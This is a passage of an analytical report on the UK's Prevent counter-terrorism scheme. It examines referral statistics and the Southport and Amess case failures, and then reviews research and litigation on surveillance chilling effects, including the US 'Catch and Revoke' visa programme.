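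Her office looked more closely at 166 third or later referrals made since January 2023. Even after repeated referrals, 61% did not reach a panel. Police saw no counter-terrorism concern in 57 of the cases, 29 involved children who had already been through Channel, and police managed 16 themselves. In the 57 cases, either several adults were repeatedly mistaken about a child, or they were right that something was wrong but Prevent was not the right service to refer the child to.

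### Is a closed referral a false positive?

Alba Kapoor, Amnesty International UK's racial justice lead, cited the 80% of cases not considered in need of Channel support when she called Prevent ineffective and discriminatory. But a closed case could mean different things.

A referral to Prevent may be a false alarm. Police have received a report about a primary school pupil who kicked a classmate the day after watching *Kung Fu Panda*, and some staff have used Prevent to report racism or hate crime. In the year to March 2025, police closed 2,636 referrals, or 30% of the total, as needing no further action. That figure isn't a count of false alarms, because it also includes people already receiving support through Prevent and people too dangerous for it.

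Someone referred for suspected radicalization could have a real need of another kind. They might be a child who is being abused or a man who is suicidal. Police "signposted" 4,363 people, half of all referrals, to other services, most often education, health or the local council. Because it is unclear what "signposted" means, this figure is an upper limit on how many people got new help at that stage.

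Or it could be a missed risk, as with Rudakubana. The Home Office review found that officers sometimes put too much weight on whether a person had a terrorist ideology, and that some cases were moved from Prevent to mental health services when both could have worked on them together.

The old case management system came closer to separating these possibilities. After gathering information, officers could record a case as "no risk, vulnerability or ideology", as a vulnerability without a terrorism risk, or as a high terrorism risk without an ideology. The current categories only distinguish "no ideology identified" from no ideology with some other susceptibility.

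Better labels would still only reflect the opinion of the people who closed the case. To check that opinion, researchers would have to follow closed cases for years and find out who was later arrested, who turned out to be ill and who was fine. The published statistics include no such follow-up. The Home Office couldn't even tell the Commissioner how many of the children already had a social worker.

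Following up on the 6,999 people whose cases police closed would also show who later committed an attack more reliably than who had been vulnerable to recruitment. If ten of them committed an attack, police would have been right about violence in 99.9% of closures but would have closed the cases of ten future attackers. The other 6,989 might still have been open to a recruiter, even though they committed no attack.

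Adopted cases don't provide a ground truth either. By September 2025, 1,123 of the year's adopted cases had closed, 949 of them with "no further radicalisation concerns". But at most 856 of the people adopted had consented to support, even if everyone whose consent was left blank had agreed. So at least 93 people left with this result although officials had recorded them as not consenting. The real number is probably above 400, because cases without consent have to close and only 174 closed as withdrawals. The Home Office explains that the result can cover people whom a panel adopted only to find out whether they were susceptible, so someone who never belonged in Channel could be counted as a success.

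Officials reply to critics like Amnesty that the threshold for referral is deliberately low and each later stage is stricter. On this view, closing a case means that the filter has worked. Officials also deny that the lack of an ideology makes a referral inappropriate, since the aim is to reach people before an ideology takes hold. The Home Office attributes the number of such cases to an "increasingly fragmented ideological landscape".

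This is a good answer to the claim that four in five referrals are wrong. A doctor who sends ten patients for a scan and finds one tumour hasn't made nine mistakes. But the answer holds only if referral does little harm and people who need a different kind of help get it. These records don't measure the harm, and the Commissioner's data give reason to doubt that people get the help.

### More cases, decided less evenly

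The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, linked rising workloads to a risk of uneven decisions on borderline cases. It said in November 2026 that the Home Office had not done enough to understand or respond to the pressure.

Regional figures are consistent with that warning. In the year to March 2025, police in the North West, which includes Southport, sent 31% of referrals to a panel, while those in the West Midlands sent 17%. Panels then adopted 76% of the cases they discussed in the North West and 95% in the West Midlands. North West police seem to have sent more doubtful cases to panels and left the panels to reject them. The regions may also have received different kinds of referral, and only a comparison of similar cases could rule that out.

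The government's main remedy is the Prevent Assessment Framework, introduced in September 2024. The Home Office's *Letter from Home Secretary to Timothy Jacques Response to Lessons for Prevent* (2026) says the framework has made decisions better and more consistent. The thresholds review had found in May 2025 that staff were not yet applying the framework's guidance consistently. The auditors issued their warning more than two years after its launch, so a common form has evidently not removed the problem.

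Prevent funding for councils has fallen since 2020–21 while referrals have roughly doubled, although the pandemic made 2020–21 an unusually quiet year. *Home Office halves counter-terrorism Prevent cash for councils* (Merrick, 2026) reports that the Home Office will give 27 priority councils £4.4 million in 2026–27, down from £9.5 million shared among 45 councils in 2020–21. Over the same period, the Home Office underspent its Prevent budget by an average of 17% a year.

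Police argue that the volume of referrals is itself dangerous. In SP Chronicle's *‘Overwhelmed’ Prevent at risk of missing threats as referrals rise*, a reprint of Vikram Dodd's April 2026 interview for the Guardian, the head of Counter Terrorism Policing, Laurence Taylor, says that more referrals make assessments take longer, and that time spent on people who aren't vulnerable to radicalization makes officers more likely to overlook someone who is. With the same number of officers as in 2023–24, each referral in the year to September 2025 would have received about a third less of their time.

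The mechanism is plausible, and participants in the review's focus groups also said there was too little capacity to consider decisions thoroughly. The statistics neither confirm nor refute it. The share of cases that police sent to panels went up as referrals rose, whereas overloaded teams might be expected to close more cases early. But police might instead be making hastier decisions both to close cases and to send them to panels, which would not change the share.

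Taylor, the country's most senior counter-terrorism officer, proposes a separate route for people who are interested in violence but have no ideology, because he thinks Prevent "is set up to deal with an ideology". But the thresholds review concluded that a person can qualify for Prevent without any identifiable ideology. Taylor would therefore send a boy who watches beheadings and talks about school shootings elsewhere, while the department that runs Prevent might accept him. Until they agree, nobody can say whether the boy's referral is a false positive.

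Some sorting happens before the records begin. The Home Office review found that staff sometimes used the "check" step to ask local Prevent officials, including police, whether a case was worth submitting. Officials wanted to stop this because only counter-terrorism police are supposed to make that decision, using the full form. Asking informally probably spares some people a needless police file. But if staff are advised not to submit a case, the person never enters the statistics, so the records can't show whether that advice was wrong.

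## Wrongful referrals and missed attackers in case reports and inquiries

Referral statistics show how many cases police closed, but not how a referral affected someone's life or what officers knew when they closed a case. Court judgments, campaigners' reports and the inquiries that follow attacks cover both, though mostly for cases that went badly enough for someone to investigate.

### Children referred by mistake

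The most famous story of a mistaken referral is also one of the least reliable. In January 2016 the BBC reported that police had visited a ten-year-old Muslim boy in Lancashire after he wrote at school that he lived in a "terrorist house", when he meant a terraced one. News outlets around the world repeated the story. Lancashire Police criticized the BBC and denied that a spelling mistake had prompted the visit, and Anderson considers the story "highly misleading". He accepts that some other stories are true, including one about children detained over a toy gun.

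A 2020 High Court case, *R (II) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis*, is firmer evidence of harm. The Metropolitan Police were still holding a child's personal data after his referral and wanted to keep it. The court cited a senior counter-terrorism officer's argument that radicalization is a process, so information from a single moment rarely gives the complete picture. That is a reasonable argument for keeping referral records in general, but the court found that it didn't justify keeping this child's.

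Campaign groups have published longer collections of complaints. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Eroding Trust* (2016) covers health and education, Medact's *False Positives* (2020) covers healthcare, and Amnesty International's *This is the Thought Police* (2023) focuses on free expression. The complaints Anderson finds in this literature include secrecy, stigma, suspicion of peaceful religious expression, and patients and pupils losing trust in doctors and teachers.

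Collections like these can't show how common such harm is, because they include only people who come forward. A family whose son had one short conversation with an officer has little reason to contact Amnesty, and a family that never learned of the referral can't report it. So the collections probably contain too many of the worst experiences.

Anderson objects that hostile campaigners, academics and United Nations reports often cite one another. He lists four UN criticisms of Prevent between 2017 and 2024. If these rest on the same few case collections, they add much less evidence than four separate investigations would. But he also blames the Home Office, because outsiders can hardly write balanced accounts of a scheme they can see so little of.

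### Where the record goes

Even if police decide within a week that Leo, the fifteen-year-old from the first section, is not a concern, they still have an entry about him on the Prevent Case Management Tracker, their national database for these cases. The entry may cover his family, social media activity and immigration status.

Rights & Security International's *Caught in the Web* uses police policies, freedom of information replies and government letters to trace where Prevent data goes. Police copy records from the Prevent database into others, some of which synchronize automatically, and other government agencies can see some of them. The report examines systems including the Police National Computer, a criminal intelligence database and the watchlists used at ports. The usual six-year limit applies to the Prevent database, but copies elsewhere can remain indefinitely. The Open Rights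 Group's *Prevent and the Pre-Crime State* (2024) also criticizes unaccountable data-sharing.

The government told Rights & Security International that most people referred to Prevent are never notified. This may spare Leo some distress, but it also prevents him from correcting mistakes in his file. There may well be some, because the file can include other people's guesses about his religion, ethnicity or mental health. He also can't use the complaints system that the Home Office recently set up for Prevent. A low number of complaints would therefore be weak evidence that few referrals are wrongful.

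The government responds that Prevent is voluntary safeguarding and leaves no criminal record. Anderson adds that taking part in Channel should not normally affect someone's education or career. The Home Office can't see police referral data on people whose cases never reach Channel. MI5 can receive Prevent information only where necessary and proportionate for national security, and a senior judge oversees its compliance.

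Most of this is compatible with what Rights & Security International found, but the two sides disagree about the word "voluntary". The group argues that police-led partnerships, which are for people who refuse Channel or aren't suitable for it, work like Channel except that the person doesn't know. Anderson replies that nobody can be compelled to accept support that needs their cooperation, and that police told him they invariably return a case to Channel if the person agrees. On either account, Leo can refuse a mentor but can't stop police from recording, sharing and discussing information about him.

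*Caught in the Web* gives stronger evidence of what the system permits than of what it has done to particular people. It warns that holding data on people's jobs "sets the stage" for police to tell employers about their opinions, but this doesn't show that anyone has been sacked. It also suggests that Prevent may "primarily" affect children from ethnic minorities, although its graphic shows that White people made up 60% of referrals. The figures do show that minorities are over-represented relative to their share of the population, but most records don't include ethnicity.

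William Shawcross, who reviewed Prevent for the government in 2023, proposed a compromise in which police would consider deleting a referral after three years if it never reached Channel and needed no further action. He thought this would make people more confident about referring. The Home Office and police decided that the risks outweighed the benefits and kept the six-year retention period.

### Three referrals from one school

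Rudakubana was 13 in December 2019 when The Acorns School, a unit for pupils who can't attend mainstream schools, first referred him. He had admitted taking a knife to his previous school ten times to "stab someone", and he had searched for American school shootings during a lesson. Six days after the school raised its concerns, he returned to his old school with a hockey stick and a knife and hit a pupil with the stick. He told a police officer he had meant to finish the pupil off with the knife.

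A joint team from the police and MI5 recommended sending the case towards Channel. The Prevent case officer instead put him into a police-led partnership, although the officer had by then noted the man's remark that the Manchester Arena bombing was a good thing. Two officers visited him at home, where he showed no extremist views. Police noted that he had intended violence against particular people and that other agencies were already helping him. They closed the case on 31 January 2020, calling him "extremely vulnerable" but seeing no terrorism or domestic extremism concern.

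They did so without any recorded result from his electronic devices or his school search history. The Southport Inquiry (2026), led by the retired judge Sir Adrian Fulford, found that the school held a record of one day's searches, which police did not obtain before the attack. The record would have shown that he was interested in gruesome injuries as well as the school shooting, and that he lied when he claimed to look only at what other pupils looked at or sent him. A different police force had examined his devices using very limited search terms, so nobody can now tell what a proper search would have found.

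In a statement to the Inquiry, the regional counter-terrorism police, CTPNW (2025), accepted that officers should have done more to get the search history and device results, and should have consulted the police's mental health specialists. Officers had recorded a decision to consult them, but the specialists have no record of a request.

The second referral came in early 2021, after another pupil reported Rudakubana's social media posts about the former Libyan leader Colonel Gaddafi. Anderson agrees with the school that nothing in them was strikingly dangerous. The same case officer handled the referral, but somebody had misspelled Rudakubana's surname on the database, and the officer's supervisor could find no earlier referral. The supervisor noted "a lack of information in all areas" and closed the case anyway.

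In April 2021 staff saw that Rudakubana had been searching for London Bridge, the site of two terrorist attacks, and reported his passionate interest in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, MI5 and the IRA. The database entry misspelled his name again, in a different way. This time police recognized that he had been referred before, but they described the new referral as a possible "knee-jerk reaction" to their advice that the school could refer him again. They closed the case in May, and the supervisor praised his "critical thinking skills".

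Anderson, who couldn't compel anyone to give evidence, concluded that the first referral should have gone forward for information-gathering and was inclined to think it should have reached Channel. He found the other two less compelling on their own. Fulford decided that all three should have gone to a panel. They differed partly because Fulford judged the decisions by what police should have known, including the material they never obtained. He called the rejection of the first referral "simply the wrong decision", as quoted in Newswav's *Southport killer’s parents ‘bear considerable blame’ for ‘preventable’ attack, damning report finds*.

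Uncertainty about ideology was a significant factor in that decision, but ignorance of the rules doesn't fully explain it. According to CTPHQ (2025), a statement from the national counter-terrorism police headquarters, one officer told the Inquiry she had known about a 2019 letter saying that people fixated on mass violence deserved the same consideration as people with an identifiable ideology. *The Prevent Counter-Terrorism Strategy After Southport* describes a similar earlier failure. Someone proposed referring the man who later committed the 2021 Plymouth murders, but he too was judged not to be a terrorism risk because he had no clear ideology.

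Shawcross's idea of deleting some records after three years would not have stopped anyone from connecting Rudakubana's three referrals, because they all fell within 17 months. The obstacle was the misspelled name. If police had classed all three as needing no further action, the last record would have become due for deletion in May 2024, about two months before the attack, and its deletion would have hindered the people investigating afterwards. This case therefore supports longer retention mainly as a way to learn from failures, which is a weaker reason to keep thousands of children's files than preventing an attack.

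The school had noticed him three times, so detection was not the main problem at this stage. Software that flagged the same searches would have sent another alert into the same process.

The later chances to stop Rudakubana had little to do with Prevent. In March 2022 he went missing, and police found him on a bus with a knife. He said he wanted to stab someone and admitted he had thought about using poison. The Inquiry concluded that officers with a remotely adequate understanding of his history would have arrested him and probably searched his home, where they would have learned of the seeds he had bought to make ricin. Fulford also found that the attack would not have happened if his parents had reported what they knew in the week before it. The *Prevent Learning Review* by Prevent Watch, which campaigns against the programme, argues that describing Southport as a Prevent failure ignores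 the rest of the counter-terrorism system. On this evidence the criticism is fair, although it doesn't excuse Prevent for closing his case three times.

### One meeting in a McDonald's

Ali Harbi Ali, who murdered the MP Sir David Amess in October 2021, got much further into the system. His school in Croydon referred him in October 2014, when he was 18. His attendance had collapsed, he would not deal with female staff, and he said he didn't want to live among non-believers. Within a month he had agreed to accept support and a Channel panel had adopted his case.

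The police then commissioned a mentor for seven one-hour sessions and three progress reports. The mentor met Ali once, in a McDonald's in January 2015. They discussed whether Islam forbids music and interest on student loans, the two subjects officials had picked out. The mentor described him as a "pleasant and informed young man" and suggested "possibly one more session", which never took place. The panel rated the terrorism risk as very low and decided in April to close the case. Nobody recorded the six-month review, and a check in December 2016 found nothing of concern.

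Ali had been lying. He said at his trial that he had known to "nod my head and say yes" so that they would leave him alone. In 2016 he bought the knife that he used five years later.

The police case officer told Anderson that colleagues in London in 2014 had an average of 25 referrals each, were very badly trained and used a database full of faults. The mentor did not press for more sessions, and said this was to avoid looking greedy. Anderson finds this hard to believe because the contract already provided for seven. The Home Office had had a copy of that contract since 2021 but overlooked it, so the first official review of the case went ahead without it. Anderson received it only in June 2025, shortly before he finished his report.

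The panel lost interest in Ali because it believed he was harmless, so it failed in its assessment as well as its follow-through, and more sessions might not have corrected the mistake. The mentor thought it could take two or three sessions to tell whether someone was willing to lie. Anderson thinks officials should have held more sessions, but accepts that they might have changed nothing. The coroner saw no information to suggest that longer involvement with Prevent would have uncovered the plot. There was also a later gap in detection, since nobody, including his university, referred Ali again in the seven years before the murder.

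### Autism as a warning sign and as an excuse

Autistic children are over-represented in referrals, and adults may be misreading some of them. Rights & Security International reports that parents have recently raised concerns about the effect on neurodivergent children. An intense interest in weapons or wars, or a blunt remark that shocks a teacher, may reflect a child's autism and have nothing to do with violence. Treating such behaviour as a risk sign in itself would produce false positives.

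In Rudakubana's case, agencies made the opposite mistake. Police handling his third referral noted that autism might explain his strong views on current affairs. After the bus incident, they put his behaviour down to a "bad" mental health episode. Fulford found that several agencies had repeatedly used autism to explain away his conduct, which he called "unacceptable and superficial". He warned that it would be entirely wrong to associate autism with violence in general, but he thought it had made Rudakubana more dangerous by feeding a fixation on atrocities and making him treat small slights as grave injustices he could not let go.

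Fulford reached that judgement knowing what Rudakubana later did, and it would have been harder to make in 2019. But it doesn't take hindsight to see that carrying a knife into school is dangerous, whatever the child's diagnosis. To judge the risk an autistic child poses, assessors need to know what a particular interest leads him to do. They can't learn that from a box marked "autism" on a form or from a score that counts autism as a risk factor.

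The official who first reviewed the case suggested a policy of routinely sending children and people with complex needs to Channel, unless police closed the case at once or judged the terrorism risk too high. Police headquarters preferred to rely on the new assessment framework. Routine referral would guard against officers using autism as an excuse, but it would also bring many more autistic children before a panel for behaviour that might not have alarmed anyone in another child.

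### Better safe than sorry

These cases have changed how people make referrals. Counter-terrorism officers in several regions told Anderson about a culture of defensive, "better safe than sorry" referrals after the Southport attack, some below any reasonable threshold.

If Leo's teacher reports him and she is wrong, the report harms Leo and his family, and she may never hear about it. If she says nothing and he attacks someone, an inquiry may publish her emails. A teacher who wants to protect herself should therefore report at a much lower level of concern than one who weighs both errors equally.

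The increase in referrals has causes besides fear of blame. Dr Horton told a House of Commons committee that the surge in early 2025 was linked to the Rudakubana case, interim guidance on violent individuals and an instruction about referrals. Some teachers were doing what officials had just asked of them. Others told Anderson that a shortage of ordinary child protection services was driving people towards Prevent.

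Professionals have also received conflicting messages. Shawcross criticized Prevent in 2023 for taking on too many people without an ideology, and two years later ministers and the press asked why it had turned one such person away. Anderson met many people who were confused by the changing messages.

Defensive referral does little to prevent the kind of failure Fulford describes. Lancashire's police believed that Prevent was in charge once someone had referred Rudakubana to it. On other occasions they considered their job done once they had told the council's safeguarding hub. Social services repeatedly passed him down to a voluntary family support service, which repeatedly closed his case, yet each agency could show that it had told somebody. Fulford's "single most important conclusion" was that this culture of passing on risk has to end, and blaming people who fail to refer may well strengthen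 it.

### Rival diagnoses

Reviewers disagree about what is wrong with Prevent, partly because they are thinking of different attackers.

Shawcross thought Prevent had lost its focus on Islamist terrorism. Islamist concerns made up 22% of referrals in 2020–21, whereas Islamists carried out 67% of terrorist attacks from 2018 to 2023, according to Anderson. Shawcross suspected that staff waited longer before reporting Islamist concerns because they were afraid of seeming racist. He also knew of no terrorist attack in Britain by someone with a mixed or unclear ideology, and doubted that such people belonged in a counter-terrorism scheme. Anderson points out that, on this view, Ali belonged in Prevent but Rudakubana did not.

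A Home Office analysis of referrals from 2018–19 to 2021–22 found that Islamist cases were more likely than extreme right-wing ones to leave the process before reaching a panel, and slightly more likely to be escalated to a criminal investigation. That fits the idea that people wait longer before making Islamist referrals, but lower consent rates or more cautious police could also explain it. A closer reading of 51 cases found no difference in the thresholds panels applied, though the sample was small and came from only three regions.

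In April 2026 the Home Affairs Committee concluded that Prevent is saturated with cases lacking an ideology, which partly overlaps with Shawcross's concern. The Independent Commission on counter-terrorism law had described the same change in November 2025. According to Dr Horton, its report says practitioners are seeing more and more young people with several complex needs.

Anderson would keep people who are fascinated by violence in Prevent and connect the scheme to a wider system for preventing violence, with one "big front door" for all concerns about violence. Counter Terrorism Policing also wants young people with this fascination to have "a clear home" (*Southport attack*, 2025), but does not insist that it be Prevent.

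Fulford's explanation fits the Southport evidence best. He found that Prevent was the most likely of the three arrangements to have dealt with Rudakubana, but that none of them suited him well, because Prevent was about terrorism and the other two were designed to protect the child or support his family. Narrowing Prevent, as Shawcross wanted, would have been safe only if someone else had taken responsibility for Rudakubana, and nobody did. Widening it wouldn't have been enough, since the 2019 letter had already confirmed that people like him were eligible.

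Neither change would have made any difference to Ali, whom Prevent accepted and then neglected.

The Home Office's *Government Response to Phase 1 of the Southport Inquiry* (2026) agrees with all 67 of Fulford's recommendations, but who should be in charge is still undecided. The Inquiry's second phase will consider a single lead agency and a shared risk assessment tool, and is due to report in spring 2027, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Southport inquiry finds fundamental failure by any organisation or multi agency arrangement*.

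### What a few cases can prove

A single case can show that a failure happens, but not how often. The Rudakubana case shows that a misspelled name could keep a supervisor from seeing an earlier referral, and the High Court case shows that police kept a child's data without justification.

Inquiries into attacks start from the attacker and work backwards, so they can overlook similar people who never killed anyone. In the year of Rudakubana's first referral, Prevent received 3,203 referrals of people with a mixed, unstable or unclear ideology, and panels adopted 127 of them. He was among the other 3,076. Whether police should have picked him out depends on how many of the rest had also carried knives and attacked someone. If there were 20, police could easily have sent them all to a panel. If there were 1,000, he would have been much harder to distinguish, and a rule strict enough to flag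 him would also have flagged hundreds of teenagers who never killed anyone. Experienced practitioners told Anderson that few such referrals were as worrying as his, which favours the lower figure, though this is an impression rather than a count.

Campaigners' collections of cases are skewed the other way, because they start from people who say that a referral harmed them. Comparing the two kinds of evidence doesn't give a ratio of false positives to false negatives, because each covers a different and unknown share of the cases.

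A random sample would avoid this problem. After Southport, police headquarters reviewed 35 randomly selected cases in each region as part of a larger exercise, which found no areas of concern about the standard of data entry. This is some evidence that misspelled names are not routine, but a sample of 35 has a 70% chance of missing a mistake that affects one case in 100. A larger sample, checked by people outside the police, could measure how often officers close a case before they have the evidence or overlook an earlier referral. This would not require waiting years to see who becomes violent.

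## Surveys and natural experiments on self-censorship

Even a large random sample of Prevent cases would leave out people who kept quiet to avoid being referred. Suppose a girl in Leo's class wants to know why anyone supports Hamas, the Palestinian group that Britain and the United States list as a terrorist organization. She has heard that the school reports pupils to the police, so she doesn't ask her teacher, and she doesn't look it up on a school laptop in case software is monitoring it. Nobody refers her, so the statistics don't change, but fear has stopped her from asking a lawful question and doing some lawful reading. Researchers call this a chilling effect.

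To demonstrate self-censorship, a researcher has to show that a student would otherwise have asked a question, and that she kept quiet because she feared being reported rather than because she was shy or worried about her classmates. The cleanest test is an experiment in which researchers tell a random half of a group that someone is monitoring them, then compare the two halves. But the volunteers know that little is at stake. Surveys reach people with something to lose, but depend on what those people remember and are willing to admit. A natural experiment compares what people did before and after a sudden event, such as a leak about surveillance. It measures real behaviour, but researchers can't ask the people involved why they changed.

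### What teachers and students report

When the Prevent duty took effect in 2015, critics predicted that it would shut down discussion in schools. The government replied that nothing in the duty stops a class from debating controversial subjects.

*What the Prevent duty means for schools and colleges in England* (Busher, Choudhury and colleagues, 2017) examined how staff had experienced the duty. The researchers interviewed eight Prevent practitioners working for councils and 70 education professionals at 14 schools and colleges in West Yorkshire and London, and surveyed 225 educationalists online. In *The Prevent duty is two years old*, a summary of the results, Busher, Choudhury and Thomas say that staff had tried to pre-empt a chilling effect by encouraging debate. Staff were largely confident about carrying out the duty, but many worried about stigmatizing Muslim students.

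This is decent evidence against the critics' strongest claim, that teachers would stop holding the discussions. It is weaker evidence about pupils, because the researchers spoke to staff, who know whether they held a debate on terrorism but not which pupils held back during it. If a teacher held the debate because she feared the duty would discourage pupils from speaking, it may still have discouraged some while her efforts encouraged others. The survey is also small, and even a random sample of 225 would have a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points. People who answer an online survey about Prevent may also not be typical of school staff.

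The main university study, *Islam and Muslims on UK University Campuses* (Guest, Scott-Baumann and colleagues, 2020), drew on a project that ran from 2015 to 2018. According to SOAS, the London university where Alison Scott-Baumann led the research, the researchers surveyed 2,022 students at 132 universities and held interviews and focus groups with 253 staff and students at six institutions.

Times Higher Education's *Muslim students feel 'under suspicion' on UK campuses* reported early results. The fears it described included stigma, discrimination and being labelled an extremist. The researchers also concluded that Prevent had made both Muslim and non-Muslim students wary of taking part in research about religion, free speech and campus life.

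If that is right, it is a chilling effect that also makes every other chilling effect harder to measure. The most frightened students are the least likely to answer a survey about their fears, so the survey would understate the problem. But students who are angry about Prevent may be the most eager to volunteer for a focus group. Nobody can tell from the results which bias is larger.

The survey is good for describing students in general but less so for Muslim students, who are 8% or 9% of the student population. If the sample mirrored that population, it included around 170 Muslim students, and any percentage for them could be off by seven or eight points in either direction.

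Ministers and researchers disagreed about what was chilling speech on campus. Scott-Baumann told Times Higher Education that ministers were accusing universities of suppressing speech through safe spaces and "no platforming" (refusing to host certain speakers), whereas her early findings pointed to the government. Both could be right, since a student can fear both her classmates and the police.

But their explanations make different predictions. If Prevent is to blame, students should be most reluctant to talk about subjects such as Islam, Palestine and foreign policy, and Muslim students should be the most reluctant of all. If other students are to blame, students should also be reluctant to talk about subjects like abortion, in which Prevent officers have little interest. Northern Ireland would make a useful comparison because Prevent doesn't run there. Comparing responses from before and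 after the duty took effect would also help, but the project began that same year, so it has no earlier baseline.

The school and university findings are easier to reconcile than the public argument suggests, because a debate can go ahead while some of the people in the room say nothing. Teachers said that debates were still happening, and students said they were afraid of how others might label them.

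The Prevent duty also covers NHS trusts, and a patient who keeps quiet may miss out on treatment. Mental health concerns are common in Prevent referrals, so some of the people who would gain most from talking to a doctor may have the most reason to be careful. Campaigners have collected complaints of lost trust in doctors, but these don't show how many patients held something back. A stronger study would compare how often patients disclosed violent thoughts before and after 2015, in trusts that make many referrals and trusts that make few.

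### Searches and page views after the Snowden leaks

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting internet data on an enormous scale. The surveillance had been going on for years, but the public learned about it that month. This makes the date very useful to researchers who study chilling effects.

Researchers usually project the trend from before the leaks forward and compare the projection with what happened. If a group of web pages was heading for a million views in July 2013 and got 800,000, the estimated effect is a fall of 20%. Researchers can also check whether the trend became flatter or turned downwards, which would suggest a lasting change rather than a brief scare.

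*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) applied this design to Wikipedia articles on terrorism. Reuters reported that traffic to pages about terror groups and their tools fell by nearly 30% after the Snowden revelations (Menn, 2016). Penney found a change in the longer-term trend as well as the immediate drop. Reading an encyclopedia is lawful and almost nobody does it to plan an attack, so most of the lost views probably came from harmless curiosity.

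Fading interest in the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 could also explain the drop in views of Wikipedia's terrorism articles, since people look up terrorism when it is in the news. That interest would probably have been falling by June even without Snowden's disclosures, and a trend line that includes a spring spike will overestimate how many views to expect in the summer. Comparing the terrorism articles with other Wikipedia pages would rule out a general fall in Wikipedia's traffic, but not a fall in curiosity about terrorism.

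*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) handles this problem better because it compares many more kinds of Google search. It used search volumes for 282 terms in eleven countries. Independent raters had scored each term for sensitivity. Some terms might interest the US government, and others would only embarrass the searcher if a friend found out. If people were reacting to the NSA, searches for the first kind should have fallen more.

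StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on a statistics blog, describes a "small but definite" change in the United States, in which searches that might interest the government decreased slightly while total search volume kept growing. The post calls a claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration". Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* gives a decrease of 5% for earlier studies of Google traffic, and one version of the paper gives roughly 10% for the terms most likely to get someone into trouble with the government.

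Even a small effect is a little surprising. In a comment published in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014), Tucker gave reasons to expect none, including that many people might not be interested in the leaks. StatsChat also reports a change only in the United States, which is odd because the NSA's best-known programme targeted foreigners abroad. Perhaps Americans saw more news coverage. If so, the chilling effect depended more on how much people had heard about the surveillance than on how much they were surveilled.

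The two studies differ on how long the effect lasted. Techdirt reports that the dip in Google searches was short-lived, whereas the change in trend that Penney found implies that some Wikipedia readers stayed away. These findings can both be correct, because search terms and encyclopedia articles attract different people for different reasons, but one of the trend estimates could also be wrong.

Neither study can follow individuals. A person who stopped typing "pipe bomb" into Google might have lost interest, or might have switched to a more private search engine and read the same pages there. Similarly, a 30% fall in views doesn't mean that 30% of readers left, because regular readers might have looked less often.

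These uncertainties matter for the earlier cost-benefit example, in which screening stopped being worthwhile if being watched cost the average user more than £61. A 5% dip in one small category of searches, fading within months, sounds like a much smaller loss than that, but the average doesn't show how the loss is distributed. If a few people, such as Muslim students or journalists, accounted for most of the dip, each of them may have lost a great deal.

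### Foreign students and "Catch and Revoke"

In March 2025, Axios' *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students* (2025) reported that US Secretary of State Marco Rubio was starting an AI-assisted effort called "Catch and Revoke". Officials said it would cancel the visas of foreigners who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups, and that it included AI-assisted reviews of the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders.

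Within days, immigration officers arrested Mahmoud Khalil, a recent Columbia University graduate and lawful permanent resident who had helped lead pro-Palestinian protests. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association (MESA) sued later that month. A federal judge in Massachusetts heard 15 witnesses and admitted 250 exhibits during a nine-day trial of their case, *AAUP v. Rubio*, in July 2025.

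The most detailed evidence of self-censorship came from Nadje Al-Ali, a professor of Middle East studies at Brown University and a permanent resident. According to AAUP's *Plaintiffs-Appellees’/Cross-Appellants’ Principal and Response Brief* (2026), she stopped attending protests, signing open letters and helping the university negotiate with student protesters. She also changed her travel plans, turned down a public leadership role and gave up research projects on Palestine. Two other professors, Megan Hyska and Bernhard Nickel, cut back on public writing, letters and protests.

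The AAUP also noticed that many noncitizen members left and that others stopped coming to online meetings or kept their cameras off. MESA expected to end the year with about 10% fewer members than it had forecast, though the shortfall could have other causes.

In *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law* (Young, 2025), the judge found by clear and convincing evidence that the two departments had acted with the intent to chill the speech of noncitizen members of these groups. The court believed the professors' accounts of what they had given up and why. Three witnesses chosen by the plaintiffs can't show how common their experience was. But each described particular things they had stopped doing, under oath and subject to cross-examination by government lawyers, which makes their evidence better than an anonymous answer to a survey about feelings.

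#### Who did the flagging

According to the trial evidence, people did most of the work. An intelligence office in the Department of Homeland Security took more than 5,000 names from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that lists people it considers anti-Israel, anti-American or antisemitic. To get through the list quickly, the office set up a "Tiger Team" of analysts, who wrote reports on about 200 protesters. A senior official then approved every referral letter that reached him and sent it to the State Department, so his review provided none of the improvement that human review is supposed to bring.

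The file on Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student at Tufts University, included an opinion piece she had co-written that criticized the university president. In the memo recommending that her visa be revoked, the State Department acknowledged that Homeland Security had supplied no evidence of antisemitic activity or of public statements supporting a terrorist organization. The official in charge of the decision wrote "actions, not words" in the margin and approved the revocation anyway. The programme's stated target was support for terrorism, so on the government's own evidence Öztürk was a false positive, which the official's review should have caught. The court examined five cases in detail and found that the government had targeted all five people solely for protected speech and associations. Those five were not a random sample, so they don't give an error rate.

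Evidence about the AI comes mainly from elsewhere. Three unions with many members at universities have brought a separate case in New York. UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the government uses AI to search visa holders' posts for views it dislikes. The complaint cites the Axios article for the AI-assisted reviews, so it doesn't independently confirm them. It also quotes a purchasing document in which immigration officials say that a commercial tool allows analysis that "would not be feasible through manual searches alone". This shows that the government wanted such a tool, but doesn't establish that it had used one to choose Khalil or Öztürk.

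The number of analysts limited the manual process. Reviewing 5,000 names required a special team and produced a couple of hundred reports. According to the UAW complaint, the government's systems could process the online activity of all 55 million people with US visas. If that is correct, AI would remove most of the limit on how many people officials can examine, but it would not clarify what they are looking for.

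Whether the software exists may hardly matter for a chilling effect, though. A student who has read that AI is checking tens of thousands of accounts has the same reason to delete her posts whether or not the report is accurate. The unions say that noncitizens have been deleting posts, that some members have avoided union events and elections, and that US citizens have gone quiet to protect relatives and colleagues. No court has yet tested these allegations, but they may be tested soon. The digital rights group EFF (2026) reported that on 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein rejected the government's request to dismiss the case.

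#### The appeal

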